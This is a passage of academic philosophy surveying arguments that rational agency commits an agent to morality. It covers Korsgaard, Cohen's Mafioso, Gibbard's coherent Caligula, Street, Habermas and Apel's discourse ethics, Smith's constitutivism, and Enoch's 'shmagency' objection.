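Piper grants, however, that Nagel has at least suggested that this event need not be a desire. She compares it to drawing a conclusion. Someone who believes both P and "if P then Q" will normally infer Q if she is thinking clearly. Similarly, believing that an act is conclusively justified might lead a person to do it, provided that she is paying attention, recognises that the belief is rational and is disposed to act on such beliefs. Piper thinks that Nagel could have argued for this but didn't.

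A Humean might answer that any state that moves someone to act counts as a desire, including the belief that a wasp is about to sting them. Altruism would then require a desire by definition, but this would no longer be an objection to Nagel, since the desire could consist in seeing that someone needs help. To object to him, the Humean has to show that some earlier desire is always involved, and ordinary examples like the flat tyre don't suggest that there is one.

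So an amoralist can't dismiss other people's needs just by saying she has never wanted to help. Their needs might motivate her anyway, as her own future needs do. But Nagel hasn't shown that she makes a mistake in reasoning if she sees the wasp and says nothing.

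## Must an agent who values anything value every rational being?

Nagel's egoist admits that other people are as real as she is, but treats their reasons as theirs, not hers. Christine Korsgaard agrees with Nagel's critics that consistency alone can't move the egoist from this position. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), she argues instead that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity, and that she can't keep the resulting reasons to herself because reasons are public. Korsgaard first gave the argument as lectures in Cambridge and published a longer version in 1996, with comments by Nagel, Bernard Williams and G. A. Cohen.

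### From a desire to the value of humanity

By "humanity" Korsgaard means being a creature that can reflect on its desires and needs reasons to act on them. A rational being of another species could have humanity in this sense. Suppose that a psychiatrist at a dinner party is tempted to tell a funny story about one of her patients. Korsgaard's argument would apply to her like this:

1. She can step back from her desire to tell the story and ask whether it gives her a reason to tell it.
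2. While she is reflecting, the desire can't settle the matter just by being strong. She needs a reason, which for Korsgaard means an impulse that she can endorse on reflection.
3. To decide what to endorse, she needs a principle that expresses who she takes herself to be. Korsgaard calls this conception of herself a practical identity, "a description under which you value yourself". She thinks of herself as a psychiatrist, and psychiatrists don't betray confidences, so she keeps quiet.
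4. She could give up psychiatry, but she must have some practical identity. Without one she would have no reasons, and she couldn't act.
5. She needs a practical identity because she is human, not because she is a psychiatrist. If she asks whether it matters that human beings live up to their identities, she has to answer yes, or she will have no reason to do anything.
6. So she must value her own humanity.

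Most people have many practical identities, such as friend, parent and member of a religion. Korsgaard thinks our obligations come from what these identities forbid. When people say "I couldn't live with myself if I did that", they mean that the act would destroy something they value themselves for being. If the identity is important enough to them, they would be "dead or worse than dead" without it, and the obligation is unconditional.

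Korsgaard acknowledges that the first four steps don't establish morality. She thinks Kant showed that a free will must act on some law, but didn't show whom that law must cover. Only a law covering all rational beings would be the moral law. Someone who treats every passing desire as a reason follows a law that covers only the present moment. An egoist follows one that covers her whole life, because she thinks of herself as "the steward of her own interests". Kant's embezzling steward fits that description.

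Korsgaard illustrates the fifth step with a communitarian, who thinks that people should see themselves as members of particular families, nations and traditions, and not as human beings in general. He defends this view by arguing that human lives are meaningless without such ties. In doing so, he speaks on behalf of all human beings and treats "an animal that needs to live in community" as an identity that gives people reasons. This is a good reply to a communitarian philosopher, but it has less force against a woman who loves Scotland and has no opinion about whether other people need a country.

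### Does whatever gives things value have to be valuable?

Korsgaard bases the fifth step on an argument she finds in Kant. We choose things because they are important to us, and they would not be good if nobody cared about them. So when we treat them as important, we must be treating ourselves as important too.

The inference looks doubtful, because something can make other things valuable without being valuable itself. A man's illness makes his medicine worth having, but he doesn't value being ill. Korsgaard could answer that the medicine matters to him only because he matters to himself. That is true of the medicine, but if he sits up all night with a sick daughter, he will probably say he does it because she matters. He couldn't care about her without the capacity to care, but that capacity isn't what he cares about.

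Erkan (2025), in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*, discusses a similar objection by Andrea Sangiovanni, who argues that Korsgaard confuses our reasons for calling something good with an account of what valuing is. Erkan also discusses Paul Guyer's argument that nobody can derive an objective value from a commitment. If an agent must value her humanity to be an agent, Guyer asks, why should she care about that? He thinks Korsgaard will eventually have to assume that something is simply valuable.

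Erkan answers these critics by amending Korsgaard's account of autonomy. On the amended account, autonomy requires somewhat more than choosing by the right procedure and depends partly on a person's relations with others. Erkan mainly wants to explain what is wrong with overriding people's choices for their own good (paternalism). The account may help with that, since most people already think choices deserve some respect. It is less likely to persuade an amoralist, who would want to know why she should accept it.

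Korsgaard's argument also depends on her rejection of realism, the view that some things are valuable independently of anyone's valuing them. Regan's Zeke, who worships Baal, would say that Baal's greatness gives him his reasons and that his own humanity is worth very little. Korsgaard would reply that he is wrong about where value comes from. Perhaps he is, but her theory is disputed, and Zeke can reject it without denying that he acts.

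The philosopher Sharon Street accepts that value comes from valuing but still rejects the fifth step. She points out that when we question one of our values, we judge it by the others. The psychiatrist can ask whether her profession matters and answer by thinking about her patients or her family. But Korsgaard wants her to ask whether it matters that she live up to any identity at all. If she sets aside everything she values to ask this, she has no standard left for answering. Street concludes that the question isn't well formed, much as the Humean did in reply to Kleingeld's reading of Kant.

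Street adds that "an agent must take something to be a reason" is true only in the way that "a parent must have a child" is true. A being who took nothing to be a reason wouldn't be an agent. That fact doesn't give anybody a reason to value anything, just as the claim about parents gives a childless woman no reason to have a child.

Some Kantians reply that Street overlooks a third kind of reason. Street accepts that an agent ought to take the necessary means to her ends, and some means, such as staying alive, are necessary for every end. That seems right, but it only returns us to the first stage of Gewirth's argument. An agent's reason to protect her own life is far from being a reason to value humanity, even in herself.

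Korsgaard restates the argument in a later paper, *Valuing Our Humanity*. When we pursue the things that are good for us, she says, we take them to be good absolutely, "in the way that makes them worthy of rational pursuit", and this expresses the value we place on ourselves. But an egoist thinks that her comfort is worth *her* pursuing. If she also thought it good absolutely, she would have to accept that other people have a reason to promote it, and say the same about their comfort. Pursuing her own comfort doesn't force her to think it good absolutely.

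### Are reasons public?

Korsgaard denies that the psychiatrist, if she must value her own humanity, must also value everyone else's simply because theirs is no different. Korsgaard finds this inference in both Gewirth and Nagel, and rejects it because she accepts Williams's objection that your reasons and mine could still leave us "eternally at odds". Even if the inference worked, it would give me only a duty to myself to treat you well. But when I stamp on your foot, I wrong you as well as being untrue to my own values.

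Korsgaard draws on the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), who argued that there couldn't be a private language. Suppose I have a sensation that I could never describe to anyone else. I call it "S", and whenever I seem to have it I say to myself "That was S". My only test of whether I am right is whether I feel like saying "S", so I can never be wrong, and a word that nobody could misapply has no meaning.

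Korsgaard concludes that to mean something by a word is to lay down a rule for using it, and that this takes two parties, one who makes the rule and one who might break it. She thinks reasons work the same way. If rain is a reason to take an umbrella, someone should take one because of the rain, and that person might fail to. When I make a rule for myself, the two parties are my thinking self and my acting self. But Korsgaard says that if I can bind myself by a rule, I must be able to bind you by it in the same way.

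Korsgaard supports this with examples of how easily we get into one another's minds. If I tell you to picture a yellow spot, you will find it hard not to. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring me, and you will probably call back that you are late. She says you feel you owe me an explanation because I have given you a reason to stop. We respond to doorbells and cries for help in the same way, and we seem to need a reason to ignore them rather than a reason to pay attention.

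Korsgaard's comparison with language supports a weaker conclusion than the one she wants. Suppose I write my shopping list in a shorthand I invented. If it means anything, you could learn to read it, and then you couldn't help seeing that a certain squiggle means I should buy milk, but you would still have no reason to buy my milk. Korsgaard herself says that Wittgenstein's argument allows a personal language and rules out only one that nobody else could ever understand. A parallel argument about reasons would rule out only reasons that nobody else could understand, and the egoist doesn't claim to have any.

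In a footnote, Korsgaard also weakens the example of calling someone's name. Strictly, she says, other people's needs and demands, like our own desires, give us what Kant called incentives, which are candidates for reasons. On her account, an incentive becomes a reason only if the agent can endorse it, given who she takes herself to be. An egoist can hear you call, consider whether to stop, and decide that your wanting her to stop doesn't count as a reason.

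Korsgaard's most persuasive example is a student who comes to a teacher's office and asks to talk. The teacher has to finish a letter and go home, so they agree to meet at three the next day. Korsgaard says that they have reasoned together and reached a single decision. If egoism were true, each would have consulted his own reasons in private and then announced the result. Korsgaard's description is more natural. But a man selling a used car and a woman who wants to buy it can also exchange reasons and agree on a price, even if each hopes the other gets a bad deal. They understand each other's reasons without coming to share them.

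At this point Korsgaard brings in Nagel's argument from resentment, in which a victim asks his tormentor how he would like being treated that way. An amoralist who felt no resentment seemed able to escape that argument, but Korsgaard thinks nobody who hears the question can. The tormentor can't hear it as mere noise, and by hearing it as speech he admits that the victim is someone, and that he himself is just someone too. This is hard to believe, because an interrogator can listen closely to his prisoner, never doubt that the prisoner is someone, and still mistreat him.

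She argues that we also have obligations to animals, because a dog's yelp gets through to us as words do. This makes the private-language argument look unnecessary, since if a yelp can oblige me, a creature can give me reasons without sharing a language with me. But the yelp obliges me only if I take the dog's pain to be a reason to help, and an egoist doesn't take it that way.

In *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993), Korsgaard describes what public reasons would be like. She argues that the choice between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons is false, and that values are "intersubjective", meaning they depend on relations between people. Her account fits a reason that had puzzled Nagel, the reason not to twist the child's arm in his car accident case. If the reason lies in what the child can demand of you, it naturally concerns what you do to the child, not the number of twisted arms in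 the world. Korsgaard's account explains such reasons better than Nagel did, but it doesn't show that an egoist stands in such a relation to every stranger, which the argument from Wittgenstein was supposed to prove.

### The Mafioso's honour

In his comments on the lectures, Cohen imagines a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour, and not by keeping promises because they are promises or relieving suffering because it is suffering. Suppose his boss orders him to kill a man he likes. He is tempted to run away, but he steels himself because he couldn't live with himself if he ran. He has reflected on his desire to run and rejected it because of who he takes himself to be. The psychiatrist did the same when she kept her patient's secret. If her identity obliges her to keep it, then the Mafioso seems to be obliged to commit murder.

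Korsgaard replies in the 1996 book that the Mafioso's obligation is real in a sense, but that he hasn't finished thinking. She says that reflection has its own rule, not to stop until there is nothing left to ask. If he asked why his honour matters, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. If her other arguments succeed, he would then have to value everyone's humanity and give up being a Mafioso.

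The reply relies on the fifth step and on the public reasons argument, so it can't be stronger than they are. The Mafioso might think about his life for years and conclude that honour matters because men who have it are worth more than men who don't. He would then value himself as a man of honour and look down on the humanity he shares with his victims.

Even if the Mafioso came to value everyone's humanity, his code might still bind him. In a footnote to the lectures, Korsgaard says that moral laws come from a more fundamental identity than our other laws do, but that she hasn't shown that the other laws disappear or always give way. That would leave the Mafioso with an obligation to kill the man and an obligation to spare him, with no rule for choosing between them.

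Mitchell-Yellin (2016), in *Deep Reflection*, defends the stricter view that immorality is always irrational and that moral obligations override all others. He thinks Cohen overlooks how often people act immorally because they have reflected inadequately, and he makes the same complaint about J. David Velleman, who had argued that Korsgaard's theory concedes too much to people like the Mafioso. Inadequate reflection probably explains a lot of wrongdoing. Many real criminals say they do it for their families or because their victims deserved it, and they might struggle to defend these reasons if questioned further. But Cohen's Mafioso offers no such excuses, and to show that he has reflected inadequately, Mitchell-Yellin needs to know what he would conclude if he reflected adequately.

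Cohen also doubts that obligation has much to do with identity. In a passage that Downing quotes, he calls it "a huge exaggeration" to say that an obligation always responds to a threatened loss of identity. If he gave nothing to distant people who were dying, he would feel bad, but he would still be himself. He might even think, "how typical of me, to be so bloody selfish". Cohen's point is that much of what he thinks wrong doesn't threaten his identity at all, not just that an identity can survive some wrongdoing. This seems right, but it also applies to the Mafioso. He could probably let his friend go and remain himself, so Korsgaard might have done better to say that his code never obliged him to kill.

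### The ideally coherent Caligula

The Mafioso at least cares about honour, which might give someone a way to start arguing with him. Gibbard (1999) considers a harder case in *Morality as consistency in living*, a discussion of Korsgaard's lectures. His example is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible. This Caligula is ideally coherent. He knows all the relevant facts, makes no errors of logic and understands everything that follows from his aim.

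Korsgaard's theory implies that the sadist must have made a mistake. On her account, he has to value his own humanity as the source of his reasons, and his victims can make him see that theirs has the same value. But he seems able to remain coherent in response to both claims. If he asks why suffering matters, he can say that it is worth causing, without appealing to his own humanity. And he doesn't treat his victims' cries as noise, since he wants to hurt beings who mind being hurt and have good reason to mind. When one of them begs him to stop, he understands that she has a reason to want him to stop, and he takes this as a reason to go on.

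Street thinks that such a person is possible, and that he has a reason to torture people. She calls her view Humean constructivism. Constructivists think that truths about value are built up from the standpoint of someone who values things. Walden describes how the two main branches of constructivism disagree. Kantians such as Korsgaard think that using practical reason at all commits us to the categorical imperative, and that specific duties follow from it. Street denies that practical reason as such commits anyone to much.

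On Street's view, what an agent has reason to do depends on what follows from her values, together with the facts. She can be badly mistaken about this. If a man wants above all to live to see his grandchildren and smokes because he believes it is harmless, he has a strong reason to stop, whatever he thinks. But he is mistaken by the standard of his own values. People have similar reasons because human beings start from similar values, and an agent who started from very different values would have very different reasons. Street later argued (2016) that one conclusion about reasons holds from every agent's standpoint, because everyone who cares about anything faces the loss of it, but this conclusion falls well short of a rule against torture.

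On her view, people who value their own lives and the lives of others still have excellent reasons to lock Caligula up, but they can't say that he has overlooked a reason he himself has.

Many people find this hard to accept, and a realist will say that Caligula does overlook a reason, the badness of suffering. Nagel in his later work would presumably say of Caligula what he said of Hume's man with the scratched finger, that he is unreasonable without contradicting himself. Street replies to realists that Caligula is as sure of his values as we are of ours, and that a great many other coherent sets of values are possible. She thinks that if the truth about value didn't depend on what anyone values, our values matching it would be like winning a lottery. A realist can reply that these sets of values aren't equally likely to be correct, and that the badness of suffering is itself evidence against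 Caligula's. It is odd to expect the realist to treat the question as open just because someone could consistently disagree.

This dispute doesn't help Korsgaard, because both sides accept that Caligula is coherent. To show that he isn't, she would have to find two of his commitments that conflict, and the value of humanity doesn't seem to be one of his commitments.

Very few cruel people are like him. The historical Caligula wanted to stay alive and enjoy being emperor, and he treated the officers of his own guard so badly that some of them murdered him. On Street's view, he had strong reasons to behave better, but these came from the other things he wanted. An emperor with more loyal guards would have had fewer such reasons.

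## Does arguing with others, or reasoning well, already involve moral norms?

Korsgaard tried to show that having reasons at all ties a person to others. Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas make the narrower claim that anyone who seriously tries to show another person that something is true or right has already accepted certain rules for dealing with that person. In their theory, discourse ethics, they try to derive a moral principle from those rules. Michael Smith starts instead with a single agent who knows things and pursues what she wants, and asks what she would be like if she were ideally good at both.

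### What an arguer takes for granted

Suppose a woman says "I do not exist." Her sentence is logically consistent, since she might never have been born, but she can't say it truly because she has to exist to say it. Apel and Habermas call this a performative contradiction. *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas. A Realistic Relaunch* defines it as a clash between what a speaker claims and something she must presuppose to make a valid claim.

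Apel and Habermas think arguments have presuppositions of this kind. If I try to prove to you that a bridge is unsafe, I can't coherently add that I am lying about the evidence, that you will lose your job unless you agree, or that I have locked up the engineer who disagrees with me. Habermas lists four presuppositions: nobody who could make a relevant contribution is excluded, everyone has an equal chance to speak, the participants mean what they say, and nobody is under coercion. He knows that real arguments seldom meet these conditions, but he thinks people who argue must suppose that their own argument meets them well enough. If it didn't, anyone may reopen the question.

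Habermas gives the example of a man who says he convinced someone by lying to her. Habermas thinks the man can say only that he talked her into it. This is too strict, because people often speak of convincing someone with a lie, although the man could hardly say so to her while he was still trying to convince her. A better example is a group that silences everyone who objects to a rule and then says it has convinced itself that the rule is justified. Its members may firmly believe in the rule, but they can't offer their agreement as evidence that it is right.

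### The principle of universalisation

Habermas sets out his argument in "Discourse Ethics" (in Benhabib and Dallmayr 1990, *The Communicative Ethics Controversy*), where he concedes that rules for conducting an argument don't automatically govern what people do outside it. In Plato's *Meno*, for example, Socrates leads a slave boy through a geometrical proof, telling him to answer as he thinks and never threatening him. The boy is still a slave afterwards, and neither Socrates nor the boy's owner has contradicted himself.

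Habermas therefore tries to derive only a rule for arguing about norms, which he calls the principle of universalisation, or (U). A norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept the probable consequences for each person's interests if the norm were generally observed. Suppose a town is considering whether to let a tannery empty its waste into the river. Under (U), the people who live downstream must be able to accept the result, even if most people would gain, and they should speak for themselves in the discussion. Habermas (1998) also states a companion principle that norms can claim validity if everyone concerned could agree to them as participants in a practical discourse, a discussion of what people ought to do.

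Habermas thinks (U) follows from the presuppositions of argument together with an understanding of what it means to justify a norm. If the people downstream may speak freely, they will reject a rule that sacrifices them, so the participants can't agree until they find a rule everyone can accept. This is plausible if the participants judge norms by how they affect people's interests. But the presuppositions concern who may speak and under what conditions, and they don't settle what counts as a good reason. Regan's Zeke could come to the meeting, let everyone speak and argue sincerely that a norm is valid if it pleases Baal, without contradicting anything he presupposes by arguing. To exclude his view, Habermas needs the further premise that a norm must be justified by its effects on each person's interests, which is already close to a moral principle.

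### Apel's ultimate foundation

Apel held that a presupposition has an ultimate foundation if nobody can dispute it without a performative contradiction and nobody can prove it without already relying on it. A sceptic who argues against the rules of argument has to use them, so Apel thought her objection defeats itself. But Habermas, according to Rapic (2019) in *Normativität und Geschichte*, thinks nobody can provide an ultimate justification of basic ethical norms.

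Habermas accepts that people who argue can't avoid presupposing something. But a list of these presuppositions is a philosopher's description of what speakers know how to do, and it can be wrong, just as a linguist can misstate the rule that English speakers follow when they form questions. So a sceptic who argues must follow some rules, but she can consistently deny that they are the ones on Apel's list. This is a good reply, and it affects the items that matter most for morality, such as the rule that no one may be excluded from the discussion. It is hard to see how anyone could argue without caring about consistency, but two people could easily argue well about chess while refusing to let anyone else join in.

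Habermas doesn't think much is lost, because he thinks everyday moral intuitions can do without a philosopher's proof. Vallaeys calls this a weak version of the foundation. It may be enough for most people, but not for an amoralist, who gives those intuitions no weight. Habermas and his friend Apel never settled the matter. Habermas's essay on Apel's philosophy, *Da semântica formal à pragmática transcendental* (2020), ends with problems he still saw in Apel's justification.

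### People who don't argue with those they affect

Suppose some landlords meet to decide whether to evict their tenants. They are honest with one another and each has a say, but they don't consult the tenants. If they conclude that the evictions would be *right*, a defender of discourse ethics can fairly object that they have made a claim anyone may challenge while excluding the people most likely to know what is wrong with it. But the landlords may conclude only that the evictions would be profitable. Habermas calls it strategic action when people try to get results from others without trying to reach an understanding with them. Landlords who act strategically and never claim to be justified don't contradict themselves.

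Habermas replies that nobody can live like this all the time. Children learn to speak, and learn who they are, by reaching an understanding with other people, and he thinks that withdrawing from this for long would lead an adult to suicide or severe mental illness. He may well be right about human beings, but the landlords haven't withdrawn from reaching an understanding with others. They talk openly with each other and with their families, and act strategically only towards their tenants. His reply also depends on how human minds develop, so it may not apply to every possible agent.

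Apel argues, more ambitiously, that even solitary thinking is a kind of argument. A landlord working out her finances uses a shared language and considers objections others might raise. Apel concludes that she presupposes an "ideal communication community", an unlimited community of people who could check her reasoning. However, she need only presuppose that any competent person could check her sums, and her tenant could check them, agree that they are correct and still be evicted.

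### Smith's ideal agent

Smith's argument applies even to an agent who never talks to anyone. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (2013), he starts from Judith Jarvis Thomson's observation that some kinds of thing come with a standard of success. A good toaster browns bread without burning it, and a good burglar steals reliably without getting caught, but there is no standard for being a good pebble. Smith thinks that agents also come with a standard. Agents can know the world and realise their desires in it, so an ideal agent fully has and uses both capacities. On his theory, what you have reason to want depends on what you would want if you were an ideal agent.

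Nothing so far limits what this ideal agent could want. Smith imagines a man who wants only to have fun and tortures a baby to have it. If Hume is right about desires, the man's ideal counterpart might want the same thing and be better at getting it. Smith therefore needs to show that all ideal agents share certain desires.

Smith begins with a conflict between the two capacities. Suppose a mother wants, for its own sake, to believe that her missing son is alive. If she is ideally good at getting what she wants, she will believe it whether or not it is true, but if she is ideally good at knowing the world, she will believe it only if it is true, so she can't be ideally good at both. Smith proposes that an ideal agent has a *dominant* desire, one that overrides whatever else she wants, not to interfere with her own capacity for knowledge. With this desire, the mother might still wish to believe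 that her son is alive, but she wouldn't let that wish stop her from finding out whether he is.

A Humean can reply that knowing things and getting what you want are separate achievements that sometimes conflict, as speed and safety do in a car. Smith thinks this is the Humean's best reply, but says we should accept a divided ideal only if nothing would make it more unified. The dominant desire would make it more unified, but so would having no desires about one's own beliefs. The second option would rule out one unusual sort of desire without requiring any other.

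Smith next extends the argument to the future. Someone who plans to deceive herself next year seems to him no better an agent than someone who deceives herself now. He concludes that an ideal agent wants to preserve her capacities and not to interfere with her later use of them. She wouldn't, for instance, take steps now to frustrate desires she might acquire later. Nagel also extended his argument from a person's future to other people, but he argued from reasons rather than from capacities, as Smith does.

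Regan's Zelda wants to lay such a trap to stop any future self from worshipping Dagon. Smith makes an exception for later desires that would damage the agent's capacities. This might cover the gambler who asks casinos to ban him, if his gambling is compulsive. It doesn't cover Zelda, since a worshipper of Dagon could know the world and pursue her aims as well as anyone. Zelda is protecting what she now thinks worthwhile, and that doesn't obviously make her a worse agent.

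### From a later self to other people

Smith thinks it would be ad hoc for an ideal agent to care only about her own capacities. She directly controls only her present beliefs and desires, but what she does now can affect other people's beliefs and desires as well as her own later ones. He sees "no such deep difference" between her relationship to her later self's mind and to other people's minds. He concludes that ideal agents want to help everyone have these capacities and to avoid interfering with anyone's use of them.

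A good deal of ordinary morality would follow. In one of his examples, a young man promises to meet a friend at the cinema but doesn't go because he doesn't feel like it. He has given her a false belief, and she wastes an evening she could have spent on something else she wanted. In another, a father teaches his daughter that books are full of useless information and that she can't trust anyone outside the family. He damages her ability to learn about the world and make a life in it.

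The main critic of this extension is Bukoski (2016), in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism*. Lindeman's *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, a limited defence of Smith, sets out Bukoski's objections. Bukoski says that Smith relies on a "symmetry thesis", the claim that an agent's relationship to other people isn't relevantly different from her relationship to her future self. One obvious difference is that she will be her future self and won't be anyone else. Bukoski argues that unless Smith explains why this difference doesn't matter, the thesis either is unsupported or assumes the impartiality that Smith is trying to prove.

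One of Smith's own examples supports Bukoski. Smith says that a good tennis player reliably wins his games. Such a player looks after his elbow because he will need it next season. He has no direct control now over his elbow's condition next season or over his opponent's elbow, but nobody would say that he should therefore look after both. The standard for tennis players measures a player's own play, so it concerns only his own elbow. Smith's standard for agents seems to work the same way, since it measures how well an agent uses her own capacities.

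Bukoski also doubts that an ideal agent must preserve her own capacities. He points out that a good missile destroys itself when it reaches its target. Lindeman replies that an agent's task, unlike a missile's, has no end. Telling a joke is complete after the punch line, but spending time with friends is never complete, even though it eventually stops. Caring for a family or staying healthy is similar, so an agent always has a use for her capacities. This is true of most people. But Smith allows an agent to have any desires at all, and someone whose only aim was to avenge her brother could achieve it and then have no further use for her capacities.

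### Needing other people

Lindeman thinks Smith can defend his conclusion without the symmetry thesis, because agents depend on one another. Suppose I prevented a stranger from training as a doctor and later needed her to treat me. I would have indirectly damaged my own capacities. I can't know in advance whom I will need, and it could be anyone. An ideal agent does everything in her control to remain ideal. So, Lindeman argues, she must want to help everyone and not hinder anyone.

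But other people can also be dangerous. Lindeman admits in a footnote that by helping someone I may make it easier for him to hinder me later, and that Smith has to explain why this wouldn't count as undermining myself. This problem is serious, because if the bare possibility that I will need a stranger is a reason to protect her, the possibility that she will attack me is equally a reason to disable her. Brenda, the soldier in the wood, might one day save Albert's life, but she is now pointing a rifle at him. An agent who wanted only to keep her own capacities would presumably help some people and weaken others, depending on the evidence.

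Lindeman says that a general desire to help everyone protects an ideal agent better than a desire concerning only herself, because she can't foresee when helping others will benefit her. Uncertainty can be a good reason to adopt a general policy, but "help your allies and weaken your rivals" is also a general policy, and it seems to have often worked in the past. Lindeman doesn't claim to have settled the matter, and isn't convinced that Smith's project succeeds in the end.

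Bukoski also objects that Smith uses "ideal" in two senses. Smith's theory of reasons originally concerned a fully rational agent, who is in the best position to judge what is desirable, while his newer argument concerns an agent who is excellent at being an agent. Lindeman replies that the two senses overlap, because someone who lacked the protective desires might corrupt her own thinking and then judge correctly only by luck. This explains why the mother should want to leave her own judgement alone, but not why she should want to leave a stranger's alone, unless interfering with his would also corrupt hers. Even a successful reply would leave open the more general question of why anyone should care about the standards of agency.

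### Ideal agents in company

Smith now gives other people a larger role in his argument. *The Ethics of Agency* (2025) argues that an ideal agent's capacities must be robust, meaning that she would keep them even if circumstances were somewhat different. Suppose a woman can live as she likes only because her neighbours happen not to want to deceive or rob her. Her capacities are fragile, because her neighbours could easily have had other desires. Her capacities would be more secure if her neighbours were also ideal agents and if being ideal included wanting to help her and not to interfere. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must live among other ideal agents who all have these desires.

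This explains what the woman needs from her neighbours, but Smith also has to show what she must want for them. Gewirth faced the same gap when Albert needed Brenda to hold her fire. The woman's safety depends on her neighbours' desires, so she could be safe while wishing them harm. Smith avoids this result by counting an agent as ideal only if everyone in the community has the same desires. But that is a strange way to assess an individual, like judging a sailor by how calm her sea is rather than by how well she handles whatever weather she meets.

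A very powerful agent might also make herself secure by dominating everyone around her. Smith replies that she might have been weaker, and other people could then have interfered with her. That gives her a reason to prefer neighbours who wish her well, but it gives her a reason to wish them well only so far as her goodwill helps to produce theirs, and she might be able to fake that goodwill.

The starting point of Smith's argument is harder to reject than that of discourse ethics. An amoralist can decline to justify herself to anyone, but she can't easily deny that she knows and wants things. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith calls his argument transcendental and says that either we have no thoughts with any content, or we are agents who are subject to moral requirements. Moral protection also extends to more beings on his account. Smith includes infants, people with serious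 cognitive impairments and many animals among those we have reason to help, because they too can know something of the world and act on their desires, whereas in discourse ethics someone else would have to speak for them.

The theories differ most in how they treat an isolated person, such as a castaway who expects never to meet anyone again. She has nobody to argue with, so discourse ethics applies to her only if Apel is right that solitary thought presupposes a community. Under Smith's 2013 argument, she would have to look after her own future capacities and want to help other people if she ever could. His 2025 argument implies that she isn't an ideal agent, however well she thinks and acts, because there are no other ideal agents on her island. She could reasonably reply that her isolation is bad luck and not a fault in how she reasons or acts.

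## Why should an agent care what agency requires of it?

Suppose one of these arguments works after all, so that the burglar commits himself to respecting the woman upstairs just by acting for a purpose. He might follow every step, find no mistake and still keep stealing. David Enoch turned this indifference into an objection in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), aimed mainly at Korsgaard and Velleman but also, according to Beyleveld, at Gewirth.

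Enoch criticizes constitutivism, the view that the norms binding an agent follow from what it is to be an agent or to act. In her later work, Korsgaard says that to act is to make oneself into a unified person, which she calls self-constitution. Velleman says that every agent aims to make sense to herself. Enoch is willing to grant such accounts of action, and even that norms follow from them, but he asks why anyone should care about meeting those norms.

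### Moving the pieces without playing chess

In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) explains the objection through chess. You aren't playing chess unless you are trying to checkmate your opponent, so the correct move is the one most likely to achieve that. A grandfather might move the pieces legally but only want to keep his grandson amused until bedtime. If you tell him he has missed a checkmate, he can say he wasn't looking for one, and if you add that he isn't really playing chess, he can agree and carry on. To show that he is making a mistake, you would have to give him a reason to play chess, and the rules of chess don't contain one. Even a serious player needs such a reason. If the building is about to collapse, she should leave, even though advancing a rook may be the best chess move.

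Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever feature of agents gives rise to the norms. When told that its behaviour doesn't count as action, the shmagent answers, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." The burglar could similarly say that he is happy to be a shmagent who steals and respects nobody. On Enoch's view, a constitutivist can tell him only that *if* he has a reason to be an agent, he has a reason to respect others. The nature of agency can't settle whether he has a reason to be an agent, which is a further question about what he ought to do.

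This objection is harder for a constitutivist to answer than for a realist. It might seem to prove too much, since the burglar can also dismiss a realist's claim that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks. But a realist who says there is a reason not to be cruel can fairly reply that it makes no sense to ask for a reason to care about reasons. A constitutivist needs a further argument before she can give the same reply, because she starts from facts about what agents are like, and these don't look like facts about reasons.

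### Can anyone ask from outside?

Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, argues that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the largest "jurisdiction", because people are acting whether they are playing chess, running banks, robbing houses or wondering what to do next. It is also closed under reflection. You can consider whether to play chess without playing it, but considering whether to be an agent is itself an exercise of agency because it involves weighing reasons for doing things.

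People can still give up their agency deliberately. But a woman who is considering suicide is still reasoning as an agent, because she is looking for a good enough reason and would have to choose the means if she decided on it. Ferrero concludes that nobody can stand outside agency and demand a reason to become an agent. Something indifferent to reasons might produce the sounds of the shmagent's speech, but it would not be asking for a reason.

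This argument works well against the burglar. He chooses his night, checks for dogs and brings a crowbar, so he can hardly deny that he is an agent in Gewirth's undemanding sense. It works less well for theories that define agency more demandingly, because the burglar may not be trying to unify himself, or even to make sense to himself.

Evan Tiffany objected that the agency nobody can opt out of is too minimal to support strong norms. A minimal agent might act for reasons without any commitment to Kant's categorical imperative. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, answers that this begs the question, since constitutivists deny that any weaker kind of agency matters here. But constitutivists also have to show that none does. Ferrero doesn't try to, because he defends only the general strategy and leaves deriving particular norms for later.

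### Playing under protest

Enoch anticipated the reply that agency is inescapable. Someone who can't leave the game, he says, can still play it "half-heartedly, indeed under protest", without adopting its aims as her own. In a 2011 paper, he added that moving from "you inescapably do this" to "you should do this" is no better than moving from "you actually do this" to "you should". Silverstein notes that there is usually no point in asking whether to do something once it has been shown to be inescapable. If I am falling from a great height and can't stop, there is no point in asking whether I should be falling.

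Ferrero answers the point about protest with the example of someone forced at gunpoint to play chess. She may make excellent moves, but she is only pretending to play, because she would stop or cheat as soon as it suited her. Nobody can pretend to be an agent in this way, because pretending is itself an intentional action.

That is true, but the burglar doesn't need to pretend. He burgles wholeheartedly and objects only to one thing that burgling supposedly commits him to. Likewise, a woman who can't help thinking in English can still ask why she should avoid double negatives. A constitutivist will say that a language can do without that rule, whereas agency can't do without its standards. But standards that agents couldn't help meeting would give them no guidance, and if agents can fall short of them, as wrongdoers do, it seems reasonable to ask why they shouldn't.

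According to Leffler, Ferrero has since replied that this kind of inescapability need not explain why any norm binds us. It only shows that asking, from outside agency, for a reason to become an agent is self-defeating. This seems right, but inescapability then matters much less than it first appeared to, because constitutivists still need something else to explain why the burglar ought to do what agency requires.

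### Silverstein's two questions

Silverstein thinks constitutivists should stop talking about inescapability, because anyone can easily escape agency by falling asleep. Taking a sleeping pill is itself an action, but having to act in order to escape agency doesn't make agency inescapable, just as having to do something in an office in order to leave it doesn't make the office inescapable.

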